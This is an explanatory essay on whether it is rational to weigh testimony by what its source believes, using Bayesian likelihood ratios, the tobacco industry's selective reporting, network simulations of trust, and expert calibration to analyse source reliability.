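# Is It Rational to Trust Evidence According to What Its Source Believes?

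## Reports, sources and the question of whom to trust

People learn most of what they know about history, science, politics and one another from what others tell them. Philosophers call this testimony, whether it is spoken, written or conveyed in some other way. Rowley's *Social Epistemology* puts it at the center of the field that studies how other people affect what we are justified in believing. Speakers lie, misremember and pass on mistakes, so a listener has to decide how much weight each report deserves. Listeners often base this decision partly on what else the speaker believes.

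In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), the philosophers of science O'Connor and Weatherall imagine that your Uncle Matt tells you a famous politician personally had 46 journalists killed, and that he has the documents to prove it. You also know that Matt thinks your aura will be better aligned when there is plenty of quartz in the ground. They say you might take the documents less seriously because of this belief, "and with good reason". They also think that if a pediatrician told you cow's milk has "no nutrition in it", it would be reasonable not to trust other data she later shared.

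Most people will share the reaction, but its justification is less clear. Quartz has no bearing on whether a politician ordered murders, and a genuine document is genuine whoever holds it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) recounts that critical thinking textbooks have traditionally listed attacks on the speaker among the fallacies, although even writers in that tradition increasingly accept that such arguments are sometimes reasonable. If the quartz belief is a reason to discount the documents, it must be because of what it suggests about Matt, such as whether he would notice a forgery or would present papers like these even if the politician had ordered no murders. Probability theory offers a way to state that connection exactly.

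### What a listener learns from a report

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that a drug works thinks it as likely to work as not. Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should move when new evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, two statisticians writing about forensic evidence, state it this way:

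new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. In Lund and Iyer's illustration, multiplying odds of 0.1 by a likelihood ratio of 100 gives new odds of 10, which raises the credence from about 0.09 to about 0.91.

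Suppose a test comes out positive with probability 0.8 if a hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and a listener's initial credence in the hypothesis is 0.5, or odds of 1. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the listener's odds to 4 and their credence to 0.8.

That is the right answer for somebody who watched the test come out positive. A listener who only hears about it has learned that this person reports a positive test. The difference matters because Bayesians want a credence to respond to everything one has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* formulates the norm of updating so that it applies to a piece of evidence only if that evidence "exhausts all the evidence you just received". "The test was positive" does not meet this condition for the listener, because it leaves out who reported the result.

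The report's strength as evidence depends on when this source would have made it. If the source always passes on the result faithfully, the report is exactly as probable as the result, and the likelihood ratio is still 4. But suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the source would say "positive" whatever the result. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of hearing "positive" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio of the report is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the listener's credence rises only to 0.6.

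Stronger evidence does little to make up for doubt about the source. Even with a perfect test, which is positive exactly when the hypothesis is true, the same doubt holds the ratio down to 1/0.5 = 2, for a credence of about 0.67. Uncle Matt's documents would settle the matter if they were genuine, but the chance that he would have produced such documents anyway limits how much they can raise a listener's credence. A "negative" from the same source keeps its full weight, so distrusting everything the source says would throw away good evidence. Someone who might say "positive" regardless will say "negative" only when the test really was negative, so the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and the credence falls to 0.2, just as it would for an eyewitness.

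The idea is old. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a draw from an urn of a thousand numbers. A witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 came up. Laplace described the listener's observation as "the witness attesting that number 79 is drawn". If a lying witness would name any of the undrawn numbers at random, the probability that 79 really came up is 9/10. If the witness instead has a stake in number 79, so that one lie in nine names it, the probability drops to 9/120, or 0.075. The announcement and the witness's rate of lying are the same in both cases, but in the second a liar is far more likely to name 79.

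Lund and Iyer argue that modern guidance for courts contains the mistake Laplace warned against. The guidance implies that when a forensic expert reports a likelihood ratio of, for example, a thousand, jurors should multiply their own odds by that number. They say this is not Bayesian reasoning, because the ratio belongs to the expert. A juror should instead treat the expert's figure as new information and form their own ratio for it, comparing how likely the expert was to arrive at that figure if the defendant is guilty with how likely if not. A juror who has little idea how well such experts perform should change their odds only a little, however strong the expert's opinion. Taking a report at face value means judging that the source would have made it if the evidence was real and only then, so it is not a neutral choice.

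### Passing on evidence and asserting a conclusion

A speaker's beliefs bear differently on the reports "seven of my ten patients recovered" and "the drug works." The second states a conclusion without giving the grounds for it. At most, as Rowley explains, the listener gets evidence that the speaker has some evidence, without knowing what it is.

Suppose a careful, honest source already had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis before running the test described earlier. A positive result raises that credence to about 0.97, and a negative one lowers it to about 0.69. In both cases the source still thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than false, and will say so if asked. A listener who knows this learns nothing about the test from hearing "it's true", so the likelihood ratio of that assertion is 1. The same person's report that the test was positive has the full ratio of 4. Prior beliefs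 can therefore make a source's conclusions uninformative, even when the source is honest and careful, without weakening the evidence that the source reports.

This makes it more reasonable to ignore who is speaking when people share data, but still not safe, since they can invent or misread results, or pass on only those that suit them. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, scientists share their results, whereas the agents in an earlier model by the philosopher Erik Olsson tell each other what they believe. When a scientist, Ian, tells a colleague, Jill, that he has observed some evidence, Jill estimates how likely it is that the evidence is real. She then averages the credence she would have if it were real and the credence she would have if it were not, weighted by that likelihood.

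For the half-trusted source above, her method gives a familiar answer. Given the report, the chance that the test really was positive is two thirds, and two thirds of 0.8 plus one third of 0.2 is 0.6. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that one can always work backward from a discount on Ian's evidence to a view about how readily he would report it when it is real and when it is not. A listener who discounts a source has in effect taken such a view, so it is fair to ask what supports it.

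### Three policies

Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before believing what the speaker says. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is good reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the standard objections to both positions. Non-reductionism seems to permit believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Reductionism has trouble explaining why a traveler who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems quite justified in following the directions. Under both positions, a good reason for doubt overrides a report, so it matters whether Matt's views on quartz are such a reason.

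Face-value updating means revising one's credence as if a report were certainly accurate, whoever gave it. In the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal's model of learning from neighbors, which O'Connor and Weatherall adapted, every agent updates this way, treating others' results exactly like its own. The policy is simple and personal dislike cannot distort it, but it offers no protection against a bad source.

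A listener can instead use outcome-based updating, which means revising an estimate of a source's reliability by comparing its past reports with outcomes that have since become known. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability can be calculated by counting how often it was positive for women who turned out to be pregnant and negative for women who turned out not to be. They call such methods "rather unproblematic", with the caveat that the methods treat the final outcome as completely certain, which a strict Bayesian can hardly ever do. A larger, practical obstacle is that for many of the things people argue about, the outcome becomes known too late to be of use, or never.

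Under trust by agreement, a listener rates a source's reliability by how far the source's beliefs match the listener's own. O'Connor and Weatherall defend this policy with the example of Jill, who would like to judge Ian by his past success in forming true beliefs. Her own beliefs are her best guide to what is true, so where Ian disagrees with her, she supposes that he is less reliable. She can do this immediately, without a record of his past accuracy, which presumably explains much of the policy's appeal. Its weakness is that Jill's own beliefs may be wrong, in which case she will be most suspicious of the people best placed to correct her.

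In a closely related method, expectation-based updating, the listener judges a person's reliability by their reports instead of their other beliefs. After each report, the listener revises the estimate of reliability according to how well the report fits the listener's current credence. In von Sydow and colleagues' example, if you tell me the Earth is flat, I should find a flat Earth very slightly more likely and you rather less reliable. Collins and colleagues found in a series of experiments that people do revise both their belief in the claim and their estimate of the source's reliability at once.

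Uncle Matt is hard to place among these policies. Discounting him looks like trust by agreement, since the listener trusts him less for holding a belief the listener does not share. But the listener is almost as sure that quartz does not align auras as of a known outcome. Similarly, a laboratory can measure the nutrients in milk, so a parent who grows wary of that pediatrician is doing something close to checking her record. Jill, by contrast, discounts Ian's data because he disagrees with her about the very question the data bear on, and that question is still open. The two everyday examples therefore support her less than they first seem to. Von Sydow and colleagues concede that a simple division between outcomes and beliefs may be too crude, and much of the argument over trust by agreement concerns the cases in between.

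### Three senses of "rational"

Whether a policy is rational also depends on the standard used to judge it. The weakest standard is consistency with the rules of probability. A person with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial fails it. That person would think it fair to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false, and buying both guarantees a loss of $5. Consistency rules out some ways of listening, such as treating "Matt has documents" as though it were the documented fact while also thinking that Matt might well have said it regardless. It rules out very little else. Lund and Iyer describe the laws of probability as "if-then" statements, which do not settle what to believe at the outset or how likely a given source is to err. Someone who starts out convinced that only like-minded people can be trusted may therefore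 be consistent.

A more demanding standard is accuracy, meaning that a person's credences should lie close to 1 for what is true and close to 0 for what is false. One common measure is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, so that lower is better. Take again the listener who hears "positive" and must choose between 0.8, the face-value credence, and 0.6, the discounted one. If the source really does say "positive" regardless half the time, the expected error is 0.28 at face value and 0.24 with the discount. If the source is in fact always faithful, the figures are 0.16 and 0.20. Unwarranted distrust costs exactly as much here as unwarranted trust, and a perfectly consistent listener can fall into either. Hence the title of a simulation study of the price of such misjudgments, by Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*

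The remaining sense concerns the group. A policy that works tolerably well for one listener may do harm when everyone follows it, because each person's beliefs then determine whose evidence that person will accept. O'Connor and Weatherall quote the philosophers Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, who hold that "rational individuals can form irrational groups" and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. O'Connor and Weatherall's own rule is a version of trust by agreement. They hesitate to call it rational "with a capital 'R'", but they find something reasonable in it and suggest that a scientist who took up evidence without considering its source might even be irresponsible. Yet the simulated communities that follow the rule often split permanently into opposed camps.

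## What goes wrong when every report is taken at face value

A listener who takes every report at face value has no defense against people who make things up, get things wrong, or report some of their results truthfully and keep quiet about the rest. The case for updating this way is that communities whose members discount each other's evidence can split into camps.

### Invention and honest error

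If someone invents a positive result on the earlier test (positive with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if not), they have provided no evidence. But a listener who takes the report at face value moves from a credence of 0.5 to 0.8. Inventing results takes little effort, so the inventor can do it again. Each report multiplies the listener's odds by 4, and after ten reports the listener is more than 99.999% sure.

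A little suspicion changes this. Suppose the listener allows a one-in-twenty chance that the source says "positive" every time without running the test, and otherwise trusts it to report faithfully. A single positive report still has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, and three in a row have a ratio of 9.3, which raises the credence to 0.90. After that, further positives lower the credence. Even if the hypothesis is true, an honest tester would get ten straight positives only about one time in nine, whereas a source that invents results would report them every time. Such a long run is therefore evidence of invention, which a listener who takes every report at face value cannot take into account. For the suspicious listener, ten in a row have a ratio of only 3.0, for a credence of 0.75.

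A liar can avoid giving that signal by lying less boldly. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) simulated an agent who estimates a coin's bias by watching the tosses and listening to a liar's predictions of them. In the longer run, partial lies, in which the speaker asserts something they only partly believe to be false, damaged the agent's beliefs more than outright lies did.

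Honest mistakes weaken a report. If a source misreads three results in ten at random, the probability of hearing "positive" is 0.62 if the hypothesis is true and 0.38 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.6, so the listener's credence should rise to 0.62 instead of 0.8. The source's negative reports lose as much weight as its positive ones. A source that misreads half its results gives the listener no evidence. One that misreads more than half is anti-reliable: its reports are wrong more often than right, and a listener who knew this could learn from them by believing the reverse.

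Repetition helps against random slips, which tend to cancel out, but not against a fault in the method. If a thermometer always reads two degrees high, someone who treats a hundred of its readings as separate confirmations will become very confident of the wrong temperature.

### One favorable study out of ten

Selective reporting is harder to catch, because everything the source says may be true. Suppose a company wants people to believe that its product works. It runs ten studies, each of which comes out favorable with probability 0.8 if the product works and 0.2 if it does not. If any are favorable, it publishes one and withholds the rest. A listener who takes the published study at face value applies a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the product works from 0.5 to 0.8.

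What the listener has actually learned is that at least one study in ten came out favorable. If the product works, this was almost certain to happen. If it does not work, the probability that all ten studies were unfavorable is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.11, so the probability of at least one favorable study is 0.89. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.89, or about 1.12, and the listener's credence should rise from 0.5 to about 0.53. The more studies the company can afford, the less its one publication means:

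| Studies run | Chance of a favorable one if the product works | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

The company may know much more than the listener. If the product does not work, the company should expect about two favorable studies and eight unfavorable ones. Each favorable study multiplies the odds that the product works by 4 and each unfavorable one divides them by 4, so the full set divides the odds by 4,096. Someone in the company who started with a credence of 0.5 would now have a credence of about 0.0002, while the listener who takes the report at face value has a credence of 0.8.

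Asking whether the evidence is real, as Jill does with Ian's, does not solve the problem. The company's published study is real, so if she asked nothing else, she would give it full weight. This difficulty does not arise in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, because scientists there share unbiased evidence. Outside the model, Jill also has to ask how many other studies there were and whether she would have heard about them. Registers of clinical trials help because they list studies before the results are in. If she knows that a company ran ten trials and publishes every favorable one, she can infer from two publications that the other eight were not favorable.

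Selection can also happen when no individual source is hiding anything. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang suggests that publishers' bias toward positive, newsworthy results may partly explain the replication crisis in psychology, in which researchers could not reproduce many published findings. Even if each psychologist reported one study accurately, a reader who adds up the published studies at face value will be misled, and judging the psychologists' other beliefs would not help.

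### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

Late in 1953, after the press reported that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice had produced tumors, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and promised support for research into smoking and health.

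The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) how the tobacco industry's committee gave money to genuine scientists, much of it for work on questions other than whether cigarettes cause cancer. The committee also publicized expert opinions and findings that made the link look doubtful, many of them from researchers the industry had not paid. When many groups study the same question, some will miss a real effect by chance, and the industry could collect and circulate their results. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the aim as "Doubt is our product".

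Weatherall, O'Connor and Justin Bruner modeled this strategy in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). In their simulations, scientists test a hypothesis and share their results, while policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist passes on only real results that happen to favor the false conclusion. The policymakers take every result at face value and update on it correctly, yet the propagandist could still convince them of the falsehood while the scientists converged on the truth. This was easier when studies were small, because small studies are more likely to give misleading results by chance.

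The case shows how badly face-value updating can fail, but it supports judging sources by their beliefs less than one might expect. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. The industry had access to a fairly accurate view, but its public statements were a poor guide because of what it stood to lose. A listener who trusted people in proportion to the accuracy of their private beliefs would have had no reason to discount those statements.

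### A source that never gives up

Holman and Bruner, in *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), asked what a single source like this does to a community of honest inquirers. They started from a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists gather evidence, share it with their neighbors in a network and update their beliefs. They added an agent whose results always lean the same way, whatever the evidence. The community never converged on the truth with this agent in the network.

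Collecting more evidence does not remove the bias. Suppose ten researchers estimate the same quantity and pool their results equally, and one of them adds 5 to every reading. The pooled estimate settles 0.5 too high. Further rounds of research make everyone more certain of the wrong figure, because the biased researcher supplies a tenth of the new data too. A researcher who only starts out with a mistaken opinion does much less harm, since their later results will correct it.

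Holman and Bruner then let the agents choose whom to trust. Each agent uses a statistical test to judge how probable a neighbor's data would be if the agent's own current view were right, and gives less weight to neighbors whose data look too improbable. This made the community more accurate, since most honest agents came to give the biased agent little weight.

The biased agent still won over some of the honest agents. The test compares a neighbor's data with the agent's current view, so it can only be as good as that view. An honest agent whose early results fall near the biased source's figures will find the source's data unsurprising and its honest colleagues' data odd, so it will come to distrust the people who could have corrected it. An agent that never revised its trust would avoid this mistake, but it would go on absorbing the biased results indefinitely. The gain for the group also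 depends on most members being honest and having their own data. Listeners who know about a subject only from other people have much less to test a source against.

### When credulous listeners do well

These examples make selective listening look plainly better than believing every report. Some philosophers have argued that listeners have little choice but to trust speakers. They reason that a hearer generally cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, yet people do gain knowledge from what others tell them, so hearers must be entitled to trust speakers without confirmation. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), denies that such confirmation is generally out of reach. But even if listeners can check their sources, they may do it badly, and simulations can show whether it is worth trying.

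In *Modeling the Social Consequences of Testimonial Norms*, Zollman (2015) compared agents who try to find the more reliable members of a community with agents who trust others without judging their reliability. In many plausible situations the trusting agents did better. Zollman presents this as a defense of credulity, and it suggests that choosing sources by a poor method can be worse than not choosing at all.

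Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, simulated communities of 50 to 100 scientists. Each scientist studies one of five pills and has to rely on others about the remaining four. Scientists who study the same pill share their data, but those who study different pills can only tell each other whether they think a pill works. The most credulous rule, which Mayo-Wilson calls "Reidian" after Thomas Reid, is to adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbor, whatever that neighbor studies. More selective scientists ask a neighbor who studies the pill or, if they have none, the neighbor with the shortest chain of contacts to someone who does. Each rule also has a version that follows the majority instead of one person.

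If nobody lies or mishears, and chains of contact link everyone in the community, the Reidians all end up with true beliefs about every pill. The experts on a pill in time get the right answer from their data, and outsiders' opinions do not sway them. Their answer keeps entering the network, and eventually chance spreads it to everyone, leaving no false opinion to pick up. Mayo-Wilson compares the process to a lost tourist who turns at random at each corner and, given unlimited time, is certain to reach the hotel.

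Following the majority of one's neighbors can fail, though it sounds more prudent than copying one of them at random. Three neighbors who start with the same mistake about a pill may reinforce it in one another forever if none of their contacts studies that pill. The Reidians fell behind only on easy questions, in communities whose members talked mostly to others in their own field. They were not slow on hard questions, where the experts took much longer to find the answer than the answer took to spread.

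The results changed when Mayo-Wilson gave each exchange a fixed chance of leaving the listener with the opposite of what the speaker believed, whether through a slip or a lie. No rule then led scientists to settle permanently on the truth, and the Reidians made the most errors. Scientists who preferred experts made fewer, those who preferred neighbors close to an expert made fewer still, and those who followed the majority of their closest neighbors made the fewest.

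The reason is the same as in the children's game of telephone. If each retelling has a one-in-ten chance of reversing the message, a listener who hears directly from an expert gets it right 90% of the time, and someone five steps away gets it right about 66% of the time. In Mayo-Wilson's model, listeners therefore do better when they favor sources closer to the evidence. None of the rules depends on whether the source agrees with the listener. The model also contains no one like Holman and Bruner's biased agent, because every expert eventually finds the truth. If one expert on a pill never gave up a false opinion, Reidians would keep adopting it and passing it on.

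Selective listening can backfire even when people have excellent information about one another. In Huang's model, agents estimate the bias of a coin from their own tosses and from the opinions of the colleagues who have predicted past tosses best. These records are public and accurate, yet the community ended up less accurate than one in which nobody listened to anybody. Early on, a good record is mostly luck, and the opinions of the lucky spread before the records become informative. Accuracy improved modestly when half the agents chose their informants at random, and much more when everyone waited for fifty tosses before consulting the records. Discounting good evidence also does harm. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports that it makes a community of rational inquirers slower to reach the correct consensus.

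How well credulity works therefore depends on who is talking. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and colleagues hold that people need to be vigilant because others have incentives to deceive them, while the philosopher Kourken Michaelian argues that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are mostly honest. If Michaelian is right about ordinary conversation, a traveler can sensibly trust a stranger's directions, but that gives a smoker no reason to trust the tobacco industry, which has a lot of money at stake. The simulations that favor credulity are good evidence against worrying about the reliability of honest colleagues, but they provide little evidence about sources with a lasting motive to mislead.

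### When attacking the speaker is a fallacy

Critics of the tobacco committee could point out who paid for it, but whether that was a fair reply depends on what they were replying to. In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco manufacturers, argued that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If so, smokers would have more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. Pointing to Fisher's fees does not answer this argument, but Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a gene. A reader can follow both arguments without trusting the people who made them.

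If a company says, without sharing its data, that its laboratory exposed mice to smoke and found no tumors, an outsider can examine only the statement and the people making it. Their honesty, competence and motives affect the report's likelihood ratio, so facts about them are part of the evidence.

Fisher's reasoning could stand alone, but arguments often rest on premises that the listener has to take on trust, and doubts about the speaker are relevant to those premises. An advocate can also select arguments just as a company selects studies, so even if each argument is sound as far as it goes, the listener has to wonder what the advocate left out. This worry doesn't apply to a mathematical proof, because nothing the author omitted could make a valid proof from true premises fail. Attacking the author of a checkable proof is therefore an outright fallacy, although a reader with limited time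 may reasonably use an author's reputation to decide which proofs to check.

In *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), the psychologists Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen analyze the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favored it. On their Bayesian account, the argument's strength depends on how likely Hitler was to adopt a bad policy compared with a good one. If he was three times as likely to adopt a bad policy, learning that he adopted this one should triple the odds that it is bad. If he was equally likely to adopt either kind, the argument is worthless. It would be unwise to treat the Nazi government's campaign against smoking as evidence in favor of smoking.

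In three experiments, Harris and colleagues found that people judge such arguments in roughly this way. The researchers calculated how convincing the argument should be from either the participants' own stated probabilities or frequencies supplied in the experiment, and the participants' ratings matched these predictions well. People apparently respond to how closely a person's choices go with bad policies, rather than treating the person's bad character as a reason to reject everything connected with them.

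An accusation of bias should meet the same standard. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) uses the word "debunking" for rejecting people's reports by attributing biases to them. A bias justifies discounting a report only if it makes the person more likely than an unbiased person to give that report when it is false. The tobacco industry's financial interest clearly does that for a study that finds no tumors. Uncle Matt has no known stake in the politician's guilt and no known history of forging documents, so the only possible reason to discount his report is what a mistake about quartz reveals about his judgment.

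## What a person's known errors show about their reliability

Suppose a new neighbor tells you that the Second World War ended in 1950, that whales are fish, and that the pharmacy closes at six, although you bought aspirin there at seven last night. You have good grounds for thinking all three statements are false, and no informed person disputes the facts. If the neighbor then says that the council plans to close the local school, it would be unwise to believe this as readily as if it came from someone who had got the other three right.

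Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) point out in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, a follow-up to their model of Jill and Ian, that nobody can observe another person's reliability directly, so people have to go by signs of it. Trusting people because they agree with you is most reasonable on settled matters, where agreement is almost as good a sign of reliability as a checked record. Collins and colleagues likewise think that a claim known to be false should clearly change a listener's view of the person who made it, whether that person lied or made a mistake.

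The policy also saves work. Allchin (1999), in *Do We See Through a Social Microscope?*, describes a scientist's credibility as a simple induction in which someone who has reported reliably before will probably do so again. Repeating every colleague's experiment would take too long, so it makes sense to repeat only those with startling results, such as cold fusion. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* points out that a medical researcher cannot approach every quack with an open mind either. It concludes that systematic distrust of outsiders is not what distinguishes an echo chamber, since healthy communities of experts practice it too.

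### How much one error should count

How far trust should fall after an error depends on how often reliable people make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful people are wrong on 5% of plain matters and careless people on 40%. The listener then finds that one of the source's beliefs about a plain matter is false. A careless person was eight times as likely to make that error, so the odds that the source is careful fall from 1 to 1/8, and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.11. The listener should now think there is a 36% chance that the source is wrong about the next plain matter, up from 22.5%.

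If the listener checks four beliefs and finds one false, the error counts for much less. The probability of getting exactly one of four wrong is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95³, or 0.17, for a careful person and 4 × 0.40 × 0.60³, or 0.35, for a careless one. The probability that the source is careful falls only to 0.33. Each correct belief is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a careful person, so five of them more than make up for one error. With one error among ten checked beliefs, the probability that the source is careful rises to 0.89.

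People seldom check beliefs in this orderly way. They remember the strange thing somebody said and forget the many ordinary things that person got right. Suppose a rival searches through fifty of the source's statements, finds a false one and publicizes it. A careful person would make at least one mistake in fifty with probability 0.92, and a careless person would almost certainly do so. Hearing that the rival found an error should lower the listener's probability that the source is careful only from 0.5 to 0.48. Like the company with ten studies, the rival reports selectively, but picks failures instead of successes. If the listener knows that the rival would have publicized every error, hearing of only one is strong evidence that the source is careful.

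The difficulty of the question also matters. If 40% of careful people and 50% of careless people get a hard question wrong, one error on it lowers the probability that the source is careful only from 0.5 to 0.44. Huang notes that a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult questions may have a record that understates their ability. A listener who only counted mistakes would prefer a mediocre scientist who stuck to easy questions.

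### How scientists calibrate one another

Scientists judge one another partly by comparing opinions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, summarizes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of this process, which Kitcher called calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions about a subject to evaluate a colleague's authority on it. A chemist might check what a colleague has written about compounds she has studied, and trust him more about other compounds if he is right about those.

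In indirect calibration, a scientist judges a colleague through the opinions of other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. A chemist who knows too little biology to judge a biologist can ask a biochemist whose chemistry she has found to be sound. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* applies the idea to whole fields. Most people cannot evaluate a result in particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors work. That gives them a reason to trust nuclear engineers, who rely on particle physics.

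Allchin describes similar inferences about individuals. Scientists may trust a stranger whom a prestigious institution has hired. They may also trust one who trained in a credible person's laboratory, because they assume that credible people usually pass on their skills. Such inferences can be wrong. Voice and manner can also impress people without indicating reliability, and someone can use them to promote an unsupported claim.

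Both kinds of calibration start from the scientist's own opinions, which seems to limit what she can learn. If agreement were her only measure, she could never rate a colleague above herself, because she would have to count every difference between them as the colleague's mistake. Nguyen calls this the agreement problem and answers it with the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging the listener's considered judgments. The listener thinks through the adviser's arguments, usually finds them better than the original reasons, and changes their mind. The adviser repeatedly notices the listener's errors before the listener does, which gives the listener a reason, based only on their own judgment, to think the adviser more expert.

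### What a novice can go on

A novice cannot calibrate anyone in Kitcher's way, because someone who knows nothing about climate models, for example, has no opinions on them worth comparing with an expert's. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that a novice faced with conflicting experts can try to settle the issue or try to judge the experts' reliability, and that the first approach is very unpromising because the experts' training gives them such an advantage. Goldman takes the second approach and suggests five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each of them, other experts' appraisals of them (including degrees and licenses), their interests and biases, and their track records.

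When two experts debate, their arguments usually rest on premises a novice cannot check. But the novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. Quick, polished answers are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

The number of experts on each side is informative only if they did not simply copy one another. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that this expert accepts it raises a novice's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, the likelihood ratio becomes 16 and the credence 0.94. If the second expert believes whatever the first believes, the ratio stays at 4 and the credence at 0.8. Goldman shows that even someone who adopts the first expert's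 opinion only 40% of the time adds nothing, provided they are just as likely to adopt it when it is false as when it is true. A guru and a thousand such followers therefore count as one opinion. Scientists criticize one another's work, so novices can often expect them to be more independent than this, but a small independent group may still deserve more weight than a large one whose members take their views from the same place.

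Degrees and licenses also depend on agreement, because teachers certify students who have mastered the methods and facts that the teachers consider fundamental. If the whole field is mistaken, teachers will certify students who have learned the mistake. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals have less expertise than their credentials suggest.

To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the difference may be that companies chose to pay for studies of their more promising drugs. But a novice who knows nothing else about two experts who disagree is justified in placing more trust in the one without an evident bias.

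Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, although it is not obvious how a novice could judge one. His solution is that a novice who is unable to check a claim when an expert makes it may easily check it later. Few people could have worked out in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A car owner who could not have diagnosed a fault can hear that the engine runs after the repair. A doctor who picks the medicine that works from tens of thousands is unlikely to have done so by luck.

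A failed prediction or repair gives the novice a known error that does not depend on the novice's opinions about the subject. Novices often lack such evidence. A juror, for example, cannot look up the expert witnesses' records. Goldman thinks that the few experts whom novices can check help them judge the others, because those experts train other people and vouch for them. This resembles indirect calibration, but it starts from results anyone can see, so it avoids the main danger in Kitcher's method, which is that the scientist's own opinions may be wrong.

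### When an error carries over to another subject

Matt's mistake is about quartz and auras, but he wants to be believed about a politician. Whether the mistake should affect trust in his claim about the politician depends on what caused it. Suppose there is an even chance that a single habit determines how careful a source is about both history and medicine, and that otherwise the two are unrelated. One error about history lowers the probability that the source is careful about history to 0.11, as before. The probability that the source is careful about medicine falls to 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.31. If the chance of a shared cause is only one in ten, it falls from 0.5 to 0.46, and the listener has learned almost nothing about how reliable the source is on medicine.

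A known error casts doubt on the most other beliefs when it came from a poor method. If Matt came to believe in quartz because a pleasant man at a fair assured him it worked, and he never asks for more, he may have accepted the documents in the same way. An error that came from a bad informant casts doubt on fewer beliefs. If Matt read about quartz in a magazine he had every reason to think reputable, the mistake casts doubt on whatever else he learned from the magazine, but it has little bearing on papers he got from a court clerk. Dishonesty casts doubt on what a person says about subjects where they have something to gain. A car dealer who lies about a car's mileage will probably lie about its brakes too, but has no reason to lie about the weather.

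Sometimes an error has no lasting cause. Two neighbors might both tell you the wrong day for garbage collection, one because they misread the calendar and the other because they never look at it and name whichever day comes to mind. You know of one error by each, but only the second neighbor's is a good guide to how reliable they will be about recycling or street parking. To tell the two apart, you can ask how they arrived at the day, or point out the mistake and see how they respond. The first neighbor can check the calendar again and correct the mistake, but the second has no source to go back to and will probably be wrong again next month.

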